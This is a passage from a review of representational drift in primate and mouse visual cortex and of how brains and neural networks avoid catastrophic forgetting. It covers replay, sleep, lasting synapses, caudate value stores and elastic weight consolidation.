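The closest parallel to the network measurements comes from one macaque. In *Representational drift across the macaque ventral stream does not affect all timepoints*, Anthes, Thorat and colleagues (2025) analysed recordings from V4 and the back of TE made in nine sessions over about 100 days. The animal viewed 92 objects while keeping its gaze still. The electrodes measured field potentials, slow electrical signals that combine the activity of many nearby cells.

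Decoders trained and tested within the same session picked the right object from the 82 kept for analysis about 22 per cent of the time using V4 activity and 29 per cent using TE activity, compared with 1.2 per cent for guessing. This accuracy did not change reliably across sessions, so the information was still there. But a decoder trained on one session did worse on another, and its accuracy fell further the more days separated the two. The drift was uneven, in that the main groups of similar objects kept fairly constant positions relative to one another at the moments when those groups were most distinct.

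Bondar and colleagues' finding of stable neurons doesn't necessarily contradict this result. They followed neurons for at most 17 days and compared responses one neuron at a time, whereas the decoders combined dozens of channels over months. An electrode can also pick up different cells if it moves slightly or the tissue around it changes. Because the decoder study used one animal and didn't isolate single neurons, it is hard to know how much of the drift was in the visual code.

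Responses in human V1 also seem to drift. Roth and Merriam (2023), in *Representations in human primary visual cortex drift over time*, used brain scans of eight people who viewed thousands of natural scenes over about a year. For each session, they fitted a model that predicted the response of every small piece of V1 from the angles and fineness of the patterns in a scene. A model fitted to one session predicted responses less accurately in sessions further away in time. The trend was weak but present in all eight people.

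Most of this drift came from changes in each location's average response, which rose at some locations and fell at others. When Roth and Merriam subtracted those averages, the trend disappeared. They suggest that people may have become less aroused as they got used to the scanner, that the memory task may have altered feedback to V1, or that neural activity may change at random. So this drift need not reflect any rewiring of visual cortex.

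### Drift in mice and other animals

Most evidence of drift in single neurons comes from mice, whose neurons researchers can film through a microscope for weeks. Marks and Goard (2021), in *Stimulus-dependent representational drift in primary visual cortex*, recorded from V1 in 12 mice about once a week for five to seven weeks. Responses to moving stripes stayed stable, but responses to a 30-second film of natural scenes drifted. Bauer and colleagues (2024), in *Sensory experience steers representational drift in mouse visual cortex*, found that neurons' preferred angle for stripes also shifted over a month, so the findings conflict even for simple patterns.

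Van der Veldt and colleagues conclude from many such studies that drift is usually slow in areas close to the senses or to movement, faster in association areas and fastest in the hippocampus. They suggest that each stage inherits drift from earlier stages and adds its own. Exceptions include bats that fly fixed routes, whose hippocampal codes are very stable. In the part of the mouse cortex that first processes smells, Carl Schoonover and colleagues found in 2021 that a decoder fitted on one day fell to chance after about a month. In *Coordinated Representational Drift Across the Mouse Cortex*, Peters, Hope and colleagues (2026) tracked more than 110,000 neurons over 47 days while mice ran through a maze, and found that the neurons' preferred locations kept changing in visual and other areas.

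IT cortex in monkeys may not behave like these areas. A neuron that signals a mouse's position in a maze serves a different function from one that helps a monkey recognise a face, and single neurons recorded in monkey temporal cortex have mostly been stable.

Some apparent drift may also come from changes in where people look. Yuan, Serences and Aoi (2026), in *Changes in perceptual sampling contribute to representational drift*, tracked the eyes of 14 people who looked freely at photographs in six sessions over about three weeks. Over repeated viewings of the same photograph, they looked at increasingly different parts of it. The researchers darkened the parts of each photograph that a person had not looked at and gave the darkened photographs to a network modelled on V1, V2, V4 and IT. The network's weights stayed fixed, but its activity differed more between sessions that were further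 apart.

This could explain why responses to films drift more than responses to stripes, which look much the same wherever the eye lands. It is less likely to explain the monkey results, because the monkeys had to keep looking at a spot. Arousal remains a possible explanation, though. *Contribution of behavioural variability to representational drift* (2022) found similar drift in many areas, including a hippocampal area where neurons did not respond reliably to natural images.

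### How sight could stay stable

If the representation does move, behaviour can stay the same when the movement lies in the readout's null space, the directions of change that don't affect its scores. Keinath, Mosser and Brandon (2022) found something similar in the mouse hippocampus. For *The representation of context in mouse hippocampus is preserved despite neural drift*, they recorded hippocampal activity for over a month as mice explored enclosures of varying shape. The activity changed mostly at right angles to the directions that distinguished one context from another, so the context stayed readable across weeks.

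The relations between responses may also persist even when the responses change. In Roth and Merriam's data, the activity pattern for each scene changed over the year, but scenes with similar patterns at the start still had similar patterns at the end. Stable relations alone don't keep an old readout accurate, because the rotation that made the readout fail in the two-unit network also left all the distances between images unchanged.

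If the drift only adds the same amount to a neuron's response to every image, later areas could easily remove it by subtracting each neuron's recent average. This would deal with most of the drift that Roth and Merriam found, which resembles the shared shift behind the sudden loss of facts in language models. But Anthes and colleagues had already subtracted each channel's average response in every session, and their old decoders still failed, so the macaque's signals must have changed in a more complicated way.

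Later areas could also keep adjusting their readout. Suppose the activity in the two-unit network rotates by 2 degrees a day. With the original readout, the average cat's score after *n* days is cos(2° × *n*), which is 0.87 after 15 days, 0.5 after 30 and zero after 45. A readout that adjusts every day never lags by more than 2 degrees, so the score stays above 0.999. An animal could get the examples needed for this adjustment by continuing to see familiar things, or from replay, the reactivation of past activity in the brain.

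In the macaque recordings, as in networks with readout misalignment, a new decoder works where an old one fails. We don't know whether a monkey's visual cortex also becomes misaligned with the brain areas that read its signals. The decoders were fitted to a few dozen electrodes, and the brain's own readout might rely on more stable signals. Nobody tested whether the monkey recognised the objects equally well in every session, or taught it a new task between sessions. In the networks, misalignment came from new learning and damaged performance.

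### Networks that change without forgetting

*Continual-learning rules shape representational drift* (Si and Qin, 2026) examines which ways of preventing forgetting allow drift. Si and Qin trained ResNet-18 from random weights on 20 ImageNet tasks of five categories each. After every task, they recorded the network's activity in response to the same test images from the first task. They also trained recurrent networks with 256 units on 18 short cognitive tasks, such as responding towards a signal or away from it. They used ten networks for each condition, and task identity was always available to the networks.

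With ordinary sequential training, the image networks and the recurrent networks both forgot old tasks as they learned new ones. Replay prevented most of this forgetting. It retrained the image networks on 300 stored images per old category and the recurrent networks on 300 stored trials per old task. With replay, the recurrent networks stayed at least 95 per cent accurate in almost every test, although their activity for the first task kept changing as they learned others.

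Activity patterns recorded 17 tasks apart, on the same trials of one old task, had a correlation of 0.59, where 1 would mean no change. Each unit's average activity changed least (0.63), and the timing of its activity within a trial changed most (0.43). These values are not directly comparable with the 0.67 for monkey neurons, which depends on different stimuli and on how variable real neurons are.

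In the image networks, activity changed more in later stages than in earlier ones, but the relations among the old images were better preserved than the individual responses. Si and Qin measured these relations on a scale where 1 means no change and rotation does not affect the score. The last three of the network's four stages still scored between 0.68 and 0.80 after 19 more tasks. The first stage scored only about 0.64 even from one task to the next, so the early part of the network was not stable by every measure.

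Unlike replay, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which penalizes changes to important weights, kept the representation almost frozen at the strength Si and Qin used, but the network learned later tasks poorly. The method called learning without forgetting fell between the two. The contrast between replay and EWC matches the one in *Keep Moving*.

EWC and replay differ in many ways, so Si and Qin also restricted drift within replay itself. They added a penalty for moving the old representation:

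*L* = *L*(replay) + λ · average of |*h*(*x*) − *h*₁(*x*)|² / average of |*h*₁(*x*)|².

Here *h*₁(*x*) is the activity for an old image just after the first task, *h*(*x*) is the current activity and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty applied to the last two stages. As λ increased, the representation moved less and accuracy on the first task stayed the same, but the network learned new tasks less well.

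This is direct evidence that keeping an old representation fixed can do harm, even when doing so isn't needed to prevent forgetting. It doesn't show that drift is useful in itself, because the penalty may also have blocked changes that new tasks needed, and drift may just be a side effect of those changes. Si and Qin acknowledge this and say that a different penalty might do less harm. They did not match the training methods for how well they retained old tasks or learned new ones, and they did not vary the task order. In the recurrent networks, EWC and learning without forgetting worked too poorly for a useful comparison. Replay in these networks isn't a model of how the hippocampus reactivates memories, so the results show only that a brain could in principle combine drift with stable memory in this way.

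### Whether new learning speeds up drift

If new learning causes drift, neural codes should drift faster in animals that learn more. Van der Veldt and colleagues describe conflicting evidence on this. Results from a network model suggest that additional tasks speed up drift, but Elyasaf and colleagues found that exploring new environments slowed it in the mouse hippocampus.

The conflict is weaker than it sounds because the network model contains no new tasks. Pashakhanloo (2025), in *Contribution of task-irrelevant stimuli to drift of neural representations*, studied what happens when a network has finished learning but keeps training on inputs that contain irrelevant variation. One of the models uses Oja's rule, as Flesch and colleagues did for gating, so it learns to represent the directions in which its inputs vary most and ignores the rest. Once it has learned these directions, an input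 with a relevant part *x*ᵣ and an irrelevant part *x*ᵢ changes the weights *W* by

Δ*W* = η (*W* *x*ᵣ) *x*ᵢ′,

where the prime turns a column of numbers into a row. The change is zero if either part is missing. When both are present, it disturbs the weights slightly, and learning corrects the disturbance without returning them to exactly the same place. For a network with *n* inputs and *m* outputs, and irrelevant variation of small variance *v* in each direction, the rate of drift is roughly

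η³ *v*² (*m* − 1)(*n* − *m*) / 8.

Doubling the irrelevant variance therefore makes drift about four times as fast. The exact formulas apply only to linear networks with small learning rates, but a small nonlinear network behaved similarly in simulation.

In this model, the irrelevant variation is present while the network does its task. Pashakhanloo did not study irrelevant stimuli that appear in a separate context, which is closer to what the mice experienced when they explored other environments, so both results could be right. The mouse study did not measure performance, so it can't show whether the animals remembered the familiar environment equally well. Si and Qin's networks learned new tasks and drifted further after more of them, but no comparison network kept training on the first task alone, so some of that drift might have happened without new tasks.

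Practice on the same material also affects drift differently across brain areas. In mice, repeated visits to a place speed up drift in the hippocampus, while daily exposure to a smell roughly halves it in the smell cortex. *A persistent prefrontal reference frame across time and task rules* reports that the small drift in prefrontal cortex was the same after a week of daily practice as after a week without practice.

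GoodSmith, Madar and colleagues (2026), in *The dentate gyrus controls hippocampal representational drift*, changed the rate of drift more directly. They inhibited cells in the dentate gyrus, which supplies input to the rest of the hippocampus, while mice repeatedly explored familiar virtual environments. This markedly reduced drift in area CA1. If restricting drift slows new learning in brains as it does in Si and Qin's networks, mice with these cells inhibited should be slower to learn new environments. However, slower learning could have another cause, because the dentate gyrus is thought to help animals tell similar experiences apart.

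## Lesions, sleep and synapses: what might protect old learning in the brain

The hippocampus has some of the fastest-drifting codes in the brain and is also central to the best-known explanation of why brains don't forget catastrophically. In *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*, McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995) argue that a brain that learned everything directly in the cortex would forget catastrophically, as the networks of 1989 did. In their theory, the hippocampus learns quickly and holds new memories until the slower cortex can absorb them.

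### A fast learner and a slow one

The theory draws on a comparison between people and a network on a standard memory test. People learn a list of word pairs such as locomotive–dishtowel, then a second list that pairs the same first words with new partners, such as locomotive–banana. They gradually forget the first list, but can still recall more than half of it once they stop improving on the second. McCloskey and Cohen's network lost nearly all of the first list before it got any of the second right.

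McClelland and colleagues then took a network that had been trained on facts about robins, pines, salmon and other living things, and taught it that a penguin is a bird that can swim but can't fly. When they trained it on the penguin alone, it learned quickly but began to treat all animals, and to a lesser extent plants, as swimmers that can't fly. Its answers about other birds got much worse. When they mixed the penguin in with the old facts, the network learned about it more slowly, with almost no damage to its earlier learning.

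One way to reduce such damage is to make memories overlap less. Suppose each memory activates a random 10 per cent of 1,000 cells. Two memories then share about 10 of their 100 active cells. If each activates only 1 per cent, they have 10 active cells each and usually share none. O'Reilly and Norman, in *Hippocampal and neocortical contributions to memory*, point out that firing is much sparser in the hippocampus than in the cortex, so its memories should interfere less. But without overlap, learning about robins can't help with sparrows, so to generalise, a brain also needs a second system with overlapping codes.

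That second system has to learn slowly for another reason too. Take a weight *w* that tracks the average of some quantity *x*, such as how often two features occur together:

Δ*w* = ε (*x* − *w*).

If *x* varies independently from one experience to the next with variance σ², the variance of *w* settles at σ² ε/(2 − ε). At a learning rate ε of 0.5, *w* mostly reflects the last few experiences, and its typical error is 0.58σ. Lowering ε to 0.01 reduces the typical error to 0.07σ, so *w* comes close to the true average.

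The hippocampus allows the cortex to learn slowly even from a single event. It stores the event immediately and later reactivates it in the cortex many times, and each reactivation changes the cortical connections slightly. McClelland and Goddard (1996), in *Considerations Arising From a Complementary Learning Systems Perspective on Hippocampus and Neocortex*, describe this as replay interleaved with ongoing experience.

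Replay in artificial networks usually retrains them on old examples. In this theory, however, the hippocampus mainly replays new events, and the animal encounters old material again in everyday life. This would do little to protect a monkey's memory of laboratory shapes it never sees again, unless its brain also reactivates old memories.

McClelland and colleagues also mention evidence that unmixed practice can damage real cortex. The neuroscientist Michael Merzenich told them that highly repetitive tasks involving touch and movement made neurons in the relevant sensory cortex respond much more alike, and the affected limb lost coordination. Varied exercises could correct the problem in monkeys and people. This evidence concerns touch rather than vision, but the damage resembles what happened to the network trained only on penguins.

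Later work suggests that the division of labour between the hippocampus and the cortex is less strict. *Rapid runtime learning by curating small datasets of high-quality items* cites research suggesting that the hippocampus can do some generalising. *Hebbian plasticity in parallel synaptic pathways* notes that the cortex can absorb a new memory quickly if it fits existing knowledge, and that some memories may depend on the hippocampus for life. It proposes several parallel pathways instead of two stores, with lower learning rates in the pathways that keep memories longest.

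### Visual memory without a hippocampus

If memories move from the hippocampus to the cortex, damage to the hippocampus should destroy recent ones and spare old ones. In 1990 Stuart Zola-Morgan and Larry Squire tested this with visual objects. They taught monkeys sets of 20 object pairs at different times before surgery, with 14 trials per pair, and then removed the hippocampus and some neighbouring cortex. The monkeys did badly on pairs they had learned two or four weeks before the operation, but they remembered older pairs about as well as monkeys that had no surgery.

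They also did better on the older pairs than on the recent ones. McClelland and colleagues consider this crucial because it rules out a simpler account in which the brain stores two copies of each memory from the start and the hippocampal copy fades faster. On that account, surgery would leave only the other copy, which should be strongest for the most recent pairs.

*Impairment of Visual Object-Discrimination Learning After Perirhinal Cortex Ablation* describes monkeys that learned a set of object discriminations before losing the perirhinal cortex, which lies on the route from IT cortex to the hippocampus. They had severe difficulty relearning the old set but learned 20 new discriminations almost normally. Moving memories out of the hippocampus would not explain this pattern. The old readout may have depended on signals from the missing area, while a new readout could form from the remaining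 signals. The monkeys also had mild trouble learning up to 160 problems or picking an object from among as many as 15, so the operation had also made objects harder to identify.

The older surgery was also imprecise. According to *Quality Controls*, a retrospective on this research, the label "hippocampus" did not accurately describe what surgeons had removed in some well-known lesions. In 1998 Elisabeth Murray and Mortimer Mishkin destroyed the cells of the hippocampus and amygdala while sparing the cortex around them, and the monkeys could still recognise objects they had seen before. Some effects that researchers once attributed to the hippocampus therefore probably came from damage to neighbouring cortex.

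Monkeys can also form new visual habits without these structures. Malkova, Mishkin and Bachevalier (1995), in *Long-Term Effects of Selective Neonatal Temporal Lobe Lesions on Learning and Memory*, retested monkeys that had lost the medial temporal lobe, which includes the hippocampus, soon after birth. At four to five years old, these monkeys could still learn which objects earned a reward, even when trials with the same objects were a day apart. In another experiment, monkeys had learned a long series of arbitrary links between pictures and arm movements. After losing the hippocampus and the cortex beneath it, they kept the old links but learned new ones more slowly.

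The evidence from people is mixed. Henry Molaison, the patient known as H.M., learned little or nothing when he had to memorise which object was correct in each of several pairs. But in 2005 Peter Bayley and colleagues reported that two patients with profound amnesia learned eight such pairs over many weeks. The patients couldn't describe the task at the start of a session, and their performance collapsed when the researchers asked them to sort all the objects instead.

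Visual learning therefore has a slow route that bypasses the hippocampus. This doesn't show that the route is safe from interference, because practising every object pair each day interleaves them, and the theory predicts that the cortex can learn from interleaved practice. A stricter test would be to teach monkeys without a hippocampus one set of objects to a high standard, then teach them only a second set, and then retest them on the first.

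The experiment closest to that test used pictures and names. In 2014 Maya Merhav, Avi Karni and Asaf Gilboa reported catastrophic interference in healthy and amnesic adults who had learned by "fast mapping", in which people work out what a new name refers to by ruling out a familiar item. Some researchers think fast mapping changes the cortex directly. If it does, the theory would predict this interference. However, several other groups have failed to find that amnesic patients can learn this way.

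### Where visual categories survive surgery

Removing part of the visual or frontal cortex can show whether a learned category depends on that part. *Monkeys quickly learn and generalize visual categories without lateral prefrontal cortex* (2010) reports that monkeys without this area learned categories rapidly and applied them to new pictures. The monkeys did not have to switch between conflicting rules, so the area could still help to keep such rules apart, as the separate codes in the tree experiment suggest.

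In 2016 Narihisa Matsumoto and colleagues removed area TE, the later part of IT cortex, from three monkeys that had already learned to sort cats from dogs and human faces from monkey faces. The animals were mildly impaired but could still sort pictures they had never seen. They then learned to tell cars from trucks in one session, as quickly as they had learned cats and dogs before surgery.

The deficit was larger for pictures that blended two categories. Eldridge, Matsumoto and colleagues (2018), in *Perceptual processing in the ventral visual stream requires area TE*, found that monkeys without TE did badly the first time they saw a new set of blended cats and dogs. They improved with a little practice but never fully recovered. *Dissociation between area TE and rhinal cortex in accuracy vs. speed* measured how steeply monkeys' choices switched from "cat" to "dog" as a picture became more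 dog-like. The steepest slope was 12.5 in healthy monkeys and 11.7 in monkeys without the rhinal cortex, which includes the perirhinal cortex, but only 8.7 in monkeys without TE.

Removing either TE or the earlier area TEO mildly impairs categorization, but removing both causes a severe and lasting deficit. Wang and colleagues infer that the two areas work in parallel. If so, either area can support a category when the other is missing.

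This overlap between areas might also limit the damage from new learning, since a change in one area need not destroy the information in the other. But the lesions show only that a skill can survive without TE. The skill might still be lost if incompatible new learning retuned TE, because TE would not fall silent, as it does when removed, but could send the readout misleading signals that outweigh the good ones.

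### Replay and sleep

The basic evidence for replay comes from rodents. *Rapid runtime learning by curating small datasets of high-quality items* describes how hippocampal cells that signal an animal's location repeat their patterns of activity at a faster speed when the animal rests. This replay occurs during sharp-wave ripples, brief bursts of fast, synchronised activity. In 2007 Daoyun Ji and Matthew Wilson found that the rat's visual cortex also replays sequences during sleep, in coordination with the hippocampus.

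Fewer recordings exist from primates. In 2002 Kari Hoffman and Bruce McNaughton recorded from four areas of macaque cortex before, during and after a task. In the motor, somatosensory and parietal areas, but not in the prefrontal area, cells that had fired together during the task tended to do so again during the rest afterwards. The electrodes did not cover the ventral stream.

In 2012, Sarah Eagleman and Valentin Dragoi recorded from V4, part of the ventral stream, in awake macaques. They repeatedly showed the animals a rapid sequence of images, then recorded with nothing on the screen. Some cells fired again in the order the images had evoked, and the effect grew with more showings. Primate visual cortex can therefore reactivate what an animal has just seen, but the monkeys were not learning a task, and the experiment did not test any older memory. Reactivating only the newest images could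 even increase interference, because it would amount to extra training on the new task.

Hippocampal ripples in macaques are also linked to visual memory. Leonard and Hoffman reported in 2017 that as monkeys searched scenes for a hidden object, ripples were more frequent when the monkeys looked near an object they remembered. This doesn't show what the ripples do to the cortex.

People lose some of the benefit of visual practice if their sleep is disturbed afterwards. In 1994, Avi Karni and colleagues trained people to spot a small patch of differently angled lines in a briefly shown pattern. Performance improved after a normal night, but not if the researchers woke people whenever they entered rapid eye movement (REM) sleep. Interrupting deep sleep did not have this effect. Losing REM sleep didn't impair performance on a similar task that people had learned earlier, so tiredness doesn't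 explain the result. In 2000, Robert Stickgold and colleagues found that people who stayed awake on the first night after training showed no improvement even after two nights of recovery sleep.

These experiments show that sleep improves a new skill, not that it protects an old one. Masako Tamaki and colleagues came closer to measuring protection in 2020. They trained participants on a visual task, then measured the balance of excitatory and inhibitory chemicals in the participants' early visual areas during sleep. After waking, the participants learned a second task that could interfere with the first.

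The balance shifted towards inhibition during REM sleep, but only in people who had trained beforehand. Those with a larger shift kept more of the first skill despite the second task. During non-REM sleep, the balance shifted towards excitation whether or not people had trained, and larger shifts went with more improvement overnight. Tamaki and colleagues interpret this to mean that non-REM sleep makes visual cortex more changeable and REM sleep stabilises what it has just learned. Both links with performance are correlations, so some other difference between people could explain them.

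Sleep is probably not the only thing that stabilises visual learning, since Seitz and colleagues found that interference weakened after just an hour's wait. The slow fading of responses in area AM fits an overnight process better. None of these experiments shows that replay is the cause.

### Synapses that last

Old learning could also survive because the connections that store it resist change. Most synapses that excite cortical neurons sit on dendritic spines, which are tiny bumps on the neurons' branches. Spines tend to be larger where the connection is stronger, and researchers can film them through a microscope for months.

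The brain needs a mechanism of this kind because synapses come and go even without new learning. In 2006 Dan Stettler and colleagues imaged the sending side of synapses in V1 of adult macaques and found that about 7 per cent turned over each week. If every synapse had the same 7 per cent weekly chance of disappearing, about 2 per cent of the originals (0.93⁵²) would remain after a year. Van der Veldt and colleagues note that unopposed turnover would eventually cause forgetting. They distinguish passive protection, such as strengthened synapses, from active maintenance, in which further changes keep restoring the old performance.

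The evidence for passive protection comes mainly from mice. In 2009 Guang Yang and colleagues found that mice grew new dendritic spines when they learned a movement skill or had new sensory experiences through their whiskers. Most of the new spines vanished, but a small fraction persisted for months, as did most spines from early in life. Elastic weight consolidation loosely imitates this kind of protection in artificial networks.

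Sonja Hofer and colleagues found a similar trace in mouse visual cortex the same year. When they closed one eye for several days, neurons shifted their responses towards the open eye and grew extra spines. The responses returned to normal after the eye reopened, but many of the spines stayed. A second closure then shifted the responses again without adding more spines. The earlier experience had apparently left connections that the cortex could reuse, much as a network relearns an old task quickly when its representation of that task has survived.

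Persistent spines might be unrelated to the memory, so in 2015 Akiko Hayashi-Takagi and colleagues tested the link directly. They engineered mice so that light would shrink the motor cortex spines that had recently grown during learning. Shrinking these spines disrupted the skill the mice had just acquired. Shrinking spines that had grown during a different movement task did not disrupt it, so the two skills relied on at least partly separate synapses in the same area.

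Joseph Cichon and Wen-Biao Gan showed in 2015 how using separate dendritic branches for different tasks can keep new learning from interfering with old. Mice learned to run forwards and backwards on a treadmill, and the two tasks caused strong electrical events on different branches of the same motor-cortex neurons. These events strengthened the active spines nearby. When Cichon and Gan switched off a type of inhibitory cell, the two tasks began to use the same branches. Learning the second task then weakened spines that the first had strengthened, and performance on the first got worse.

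This is the most direct demonstration of a biological safeguard, because disturbing the mechanism produced the interference, but it concerns movement in mice. The imaging of macaque V1 shows that visual synapses turn over, but it doesn't track a learned visual skill or identify the synapses that store it.

### Fast and slow values in the caudate nucleus

The caudate nucleus is a long, curved structure below the cortex that helps animals choose actions. In *Separate groups of dopamine neurons innervate caudate head and tail* (2014), Kim, Ghazizadeh and Hikosaka recorded from both ends of it in macaques that had learned the value of fractal images.

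In one task, monkeys earned juice for looking at one of two fractals and nothing for looking at the other. The values swapped without warning every 30 to 40 trials. In the other task, each fractal kept its value permanently, and the monkeys practised with sets of eight over days or months. The three monkeys eventually learned the values of 272, 456 and 608 fractals.

Neurons in the head of the caudate responded according to which fractal had recently earned juice. Neurons in the tail were not affected by these recent changes, but they distinguished fractals with a long history of reward from fractals without that history, even a day or more after the last practice and when the fractals no longer predicted reward. *Brain substrates for automatic retrieval of value memory* (Kim, 2021), a review, describes memories in the tail and nearby regions that last for months and sometimes more than a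 year.

The slow-averaging rule from earlier can show the value of having both. The rule is Δ*w* = ε (*x* − *w*), where *x* is 1 for a reward and 0 for none. The learning rates are only illustrative.

| Experience with one object, starting from 0 | Fast store (ε = 0.3) | Slow store (ε = 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 rewarded trials | 1.00 | 0.18 |
| 100 rewarded trials | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| 100 rewarded trials, then 17 unrewarded | 0.00 | 0.53 |

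The fast store adjusts to the change immediately, while the slow one keeps most of the old learning. But a low learning rate protects only against brief exceptions. If an animal practises something conflicting for long enough, the old value in the slow store will change too.

The tail may have another advantage, because most of its neurons respond differently to different fractals, whereas head neurons are less selective. This selectivity should reduce the overlap between objects and help explain how so many values can coexist. The monkeys also practised the same sets repeatedly, so some of the retention reflects rehearsal.

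Kim and colleagues injected dyes that travel backwards along nerve fibres and found that largely different groups of dopamine neurons connect to the head and tail of the caudate. Dopamine neurons carry signals about reward and affect how synapses change, so the brain may be able to update recent values without updating lasting ones.

Temporarily silencing parts of the caudate shows that monkeys use both stores. In 2013 Hyoung Kim and Okihide Hikosaka found that silencing the head impaired the monkeys' choices among objects whose values kept changing, while silencing the tail impaired their habit of looking at objects with lasting value. Lesion studies also suggest that the tail supports visual learning. *The visual corticostriatal loop through the tail of the caudate* describes an experiment by Teng and colleagues in which damage to the hippocampus alone left visual discrimination learning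 intact, but damage to both the hippocampus and the caudate tail impaired it.

This arrangement keeps an object's recent value separate from its usual value. It doesn't protect the ability to see the object, and the experiments used different objects for the changing and lasting values. To test protection more directly, researchers could take an object with a long history of reward, reverse its value for a few dozen trials, and check whether the monkey still looked at it out of habit the next day.

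### How close the evidence comes

Researchers could show directly that one of these safeguards protects old learning by disturbing that safeguard in a primate and finding that new visual learning then damages old visual learning. The table ranks the safeguards by how close the experiments come to showing this.

| Rank | Safeguard | Evidence in primate vision | Effect on interference |
|---|---|---|---|
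| 1 | Stabilisation during sleep | Waking people from REM sleep stops a visual skill from improving | Chemical changes in REM sleep go with less interference between two visual tasks |
| 2 | Fast and slow value stores | Silencing either end of the monkey caudate impairs one kind of value memory | Tail neurons ignore short-term reversals, but no test of old objects after a reversal |
| 3 | Transfer from hippocampus to cortex | Damage to the monkey hippocampus and nearby cortex destroys recent object memories and spares older ones | Not tested with successive sets of objects |
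| 4 | Lasting and separate synapses | Turnover of synapses in monkey V1, with no link to a learned skill | Shown by disturbing the mechanism, but only for movement in mice |

The sleep evidence ranks first because Tamaki and colleagues measured interference between visual tasks in people, although they didn't control the chemical changes. The order of the next two, lesions and caudate silencing, is debatable. Lesions provide good evidence that the hippocampus matters for recent visual memories, but they also damage neighbouring tissue and can't show that replay protects older memories. Silencing the caudate is more precise and reversible, so it gives stronger evidence linking the two memory stores to behaviour. The evidence on lasting synapses would rank first if the ranking covered all species and skills.

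## Networks given mechanisms taken from the brain

Researchers can add one mechanism from the brain to a network, keep the images, the network's size and the training schedule the same, and measure whether the network forgets less. The reverse experiment, switching off one safeguard against forgetting in a monkey's visual cortex, is harder to do. A positive result in a network shows that the mechanism can protect old learning, but not that monkeys rely on it.

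A network given a mechanism taken from the brain often has other additions too, such as a store of old images, a label that identifies the task, or a setting that makes it learn less from everything. Any of these can reduce forgetting without that mechanism.

### Protecting the weights that matter

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) imitates the strengthened synapses that persist in mice after they learn a skill. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, derived it from Bayes' rule. If A is the data from the old task and B the data from the new one, then

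log *p*(*w* | A, B) = log *p*(B | *w*) + log *p*(*w* | A) − log *p*(B).

The left side measures how probable a set of weights *w* is in the light of all the data, so the best weights maximise it. The first term on the right is the ordinary loss on B with its sign reversed, and the last term doesn't depend on *w*. All the information about task A is therefore in the middle term. Nobody can calculate that term exactly for a large network, so Kirkpatrick and colleagues approximated it with a bell curve for each weight, centred on the value *w*ᵢ* that the weight had after task A. The network then minimises

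*L*(*w*) = *L*(B) + (λ/2) Σ *F*ᵢ (*w*ᵢ − *w*ᵢ*)².

*F*ᵢ estimates how important weight *i* was for task A. It is large if a small change in the weight would noticeably alter the network's answers on A. The setting λ determines how much the old task counts relative to the new one. Each penalty acts like a spring that pulls a weight back to its old value, and important weights have stiffer springs.

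For example, a unit with two weights has learned to output 1 for item A, whose input is (1, 0). Its weights are (1, 0). Only the first weight affects this output, so *F* is 1 for the first weight and 0 for the second. The unit must now output 2 for item B, whose input is (1, 1).

| | Ordinary training | Equal penalty on both weights (λ = 1) | EWC (λ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights afterwards | (1.5, 0.5) | (1.33, 0.33) | (1, 1) |
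| Answer to B (should be 2) | 2 | 1.67 | 2 |
| Answer to A (should be 1) | 1.5 | 1.33 | 1 |

The equal penalty reduces forgetting only by reducing learning, so it is a useful control. EWC does better here because it leaves the second weight free to change.

EWC has no such advantage in the earlier example of interference, where A was (1, 1) and B was (1, 0). Both weights matter equally to A, so EWC becomes the equal penalty. With λ at 1, the unit ends with weights (−0.25, 0.5) and outputs 0.25 for A and −0.25 for B, instead of 1 and −1. The weights (−1, 2) would solve both, but the second weight would have to rise to offset the fall in the first, and EWC penalises the change in each weight separately.

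More elaborate versions record how pairs of weights depend on each other. In networks that only compute weighted sums, a complete record of these dependencies can eliminate forgetting. But Mahdaviyeh, Lucas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Replay Can Provably Increase Forgetting* that for a network with *d* inputs, the record takes about *d*² numbers. Storing *d* examples would take the same amount of memory and would be enough to relearn the task.

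Synaptic intelligence uses the same kind of penalty but estimates each weight's importance during training, from how much changes in that weight reduced the loss. This usually takes less work than computing *F*.

### What EWC has achieved

Kirkpatrick and colleagues first tested EWC on handwritten digits, with the pixels scrambled differently for each task. Ordinary training made the network forget the first task. Penalizing changes to all weights equally preserved much of the first task but left the network unable to learn the second properly. With EWC, the network learned three tasks and remembered them. In a longer test, it learned ten with only a modest rise in errors.

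Tasks still shared weights under the penalty. When the scrambling affected only a small central square of the image, two tasks relied on largely the same weights throughout the network. When it affected nearly the whole image, they relied on different weights in the early layers but still shared those near the output.

The next test used ten Atari games, each scored from 0 for random play to 1 for human-level play or better. Without EWC, an agent's total over the ten games stayed below 1. With EWC, agents learned to play several games. These agents also had a separate short-term store of recent play for each game, some game-specific settings in every layer and a component that identified the current game. The training schedule also returned to earlier games. The EWC penalty seems to have helped, but the Atari result doesn't show how well it works without the other additions.

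Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) repeated the digit experiments in a paper with the same title. Networks trained with EWC again forgot less than those trained ordinarily or with an equal penalty on every weight, but they learned later tasks slightly less well. The replication did not reach the original accuracy, and in a run of ten scrambled tasks EWC clearly improved only the score on the first task. Forgetting was worse when the tasks were digits rotated by 0, 40 and 90 degrees, and much milder when the rotations were 0, 10 and 20 degrees.

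One version of the replication also shows how an experiment can reduce learning without anyone noticing. Training on each task stopped once errors rose on test images that included the earlier tasks. This rule was detecting forgetting, so most tasks got only about two passes through the data. Stopping at the first sign of forgetting will reduce forgetting whatever the network's penalty, and the rule depends on old images that sequential training is supposed to withhold. Loke and colleagues therefore ran the tasks again for a fixed ten passes.

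The digit tests all used the same ten possible answers in every task. EWC performs much worse when new categories are added and the network has to choose among all the old and new ones. Van de Ven and colleagues report that methods of this type often fail to learn the boundaries between categories from different tasks. A penalty can hold the old weights in place, but it doesn't provide information about how cats differ from cows if the network never sees the two together.

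EWC has also had mixed results in large robot models. *RECALL* (2026) trained a robot model further on some of its tasks while replaying old data from those tasks only. Adding EWC did not consistently prevent the model from getting worse at its other tasks.

### Replay of stored and generated examples

Replay provides the missing comparisons by adding old examples to the new training:

*L*(total) = *L*(new examples) + *L*(old examples).

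*Brain-inspired replay for continual learning with artificial neural networks* argues that networks may need replay to learn new categories one after another. With replay, a batch can contain categories introduced at different times, such as cats and cows.

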